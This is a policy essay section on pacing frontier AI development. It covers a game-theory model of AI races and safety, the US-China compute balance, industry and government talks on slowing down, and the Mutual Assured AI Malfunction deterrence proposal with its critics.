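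The authority would have to know how much methods had improved. If the true rate were tenfold a year, the first step would allow a model equivalent to 110 times the largest runs before the halt. Tests of each new model could catch such a mistake before the next step. Companies would also press to end the restrictions sooner, particularly if a foreign rival faced none.

Larsen and Dean's cap has a smaller version of the same problem. Suddenly lifting it would let their example company more than quadruple its research compute overnight. They want governments to use the year the cap gains to put a more lasting agreement in place.

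### A model of the race

A company that slows down alone may lose to a less careful one. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this problem using game theory in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In one model, several teams try to build the first superhuman AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

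A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. Each of n similar teams then wins with probability 1/n. Extra safety helps a team only if it wins, so each unit is worth 1/n. But each unit also lowers its chance of winning by 1/μ, and losing to an equally careful rival costs it es. The benefit and the cost balance at

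s = μ/(ne)

or at 1, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because each is less likely to be the one whose safety matters.

If teams know only their own capability, each chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e), again up to 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead over the second team, divided by e. With μ at 2 and e at 1, the chance of disaster is:

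| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

It can be dangerous for teams to know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak will give up safety to have a chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety too.

Knowing a rival's capability can also reduce the danger. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's, because a team that knows it has a clear lead can be more careful. Lowering enmity reduces the danger more consistently. With five teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own, halving e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

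The same case shows what happens when only some developers slow down. All five teams start with a safety level of 0.4. If one becomes perfectly careful and the others don't change, it wins only about 3% of the time, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 58%. If four become perfectly careful, the fifth wins half the time, and the chance of disaster falls to 30%. A company that slows down alone therefore does little to reduce the risk, but an agreement can be useful even if one company refuses to join.

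These results depend on the assumptions that one winner takes everything, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that safety precautions always slow a team down. They also assume that teams choose once, cannot make agreements, and judge the risk correctly. A team that underestimated the risk would be even less careful. If Christiano is right that several developers will share the gains from AI, teams would lose less by coming second and have less reason to skimp on safety.

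It also seems doubtful that being careful slows a developer down. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A developer whose care prevented such setbacks might lose no time overall.

### If China does not slow down

A pause by the leading developers can delay a takeoff only until the first developer that hasn't agreed to it catches up. Amodei estimates that American models are usually six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company stopped for two years and Chinese companies continued at the same speed, the Chinese companies would take the lead within a year.

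Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to imitate and fewer good methods to steal. This probably holds for companies that depend heavily on copying, but it is less likely to hold for a state that responds by spending more on its own research.

Parrack thinks the American lead in compute, about nine to one, matters more than a lead of a few months in research. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The American laboratory could then slow down somewhat without falling behind.

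If the United States has nine units of compute to China's one, it could cap capability research at 15% of its compute and still use more on it than China. The American total would be 1.35 units, compared with 0.66 for China at the 66% share in Larsen and Dean's example, or one unit if China used every chip it had. However, the American total is split among competing companies. If four companies had equal shares, each could use only about 0.34 units under the cap, while a Chinese government that pooled its chips could put everything into one project. Parrack considers this objection, along with the possibility that export controls fail.

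Amodei and the AI Futures Project draw different conclusions from the risk of losing to China. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He wants to slow development instead, while keeping the lead. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk from AI very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused to agree, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

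Lifland's plan is riskier at the start. If the talks failed after a long pause, the United States would have lost some of its lead, and the model of the race suggests that a small lead makes both sides less careful. Amodei's plan keeps more of the lead but probably gains too little time if safety takes many years of work.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and dislikes a strategy in which the company races towards superintelligence in order to persuade others to be careful.

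### The state of the talks

The companies have said publicly that they would like help slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July open letter, now has 1,386 signatories from leading AI companies, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The letter warns that automated research could speed up AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

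The signatories ask for American support for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but not yet for a slowdown itself. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, writes in a personal comment that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly so that people in the field would know that others also see a possible need to coordinate. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm would have a similar effect.

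Within a day of Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with the idea of pacing, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, had objected two days earlier. Agreeing publicly is easy, though, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

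Governments have moved more slowly. In late September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, on the same day as the meeting, Trump opposed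 global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

Both leaders also want humans to remain in charge of major military decisions that involve AI, though neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). These announcements are a start, and an incident channel could be useful in a crisis, but none of them limits chips, training runs or automated research.

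### Deterrence without an agreement

States that cannot agree might still restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Meta's current AI chief Alexandr Wang propose a policy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

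*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and others, argues that if one state raced to superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and go as far as bombing data centres. A government that expected this would have little reason to race. The paper argues that states can already make such threats, and recommends that they reduce the danger of escalation by explaining what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

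The plan doesn't require trust or a treaty, and large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. The plan could also make an agreement more attractive, since inspections are better than sabotage. In the model of the race, it would lower the value of being ahead.

Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while no clear event marks the start of a bid for superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, writing for AI Frontiers, wrote that a state might miss a rival's breakthrough or wrongly believe one had happened. In reply, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear lines, and that states can make them clearer by talking to each other.

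Their reply works better for a slow takeoff than for a hard one. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's help, to estimate how much the company's research had sped up, and the estimate was still very uncertain. A foreign intelligence agency would have to reach a conclusion faster, with less evidence, and then persuade its government to risk a war.

Sabotage may also gain only a little time. Destroying a data centre would delay a project until it found replacement chips, but the methods, and probably copies of the model, would survive elsewhere. The attacked country might then move its research to smaller hidden sites, stop publishing it and hurry to finish before the next attack.
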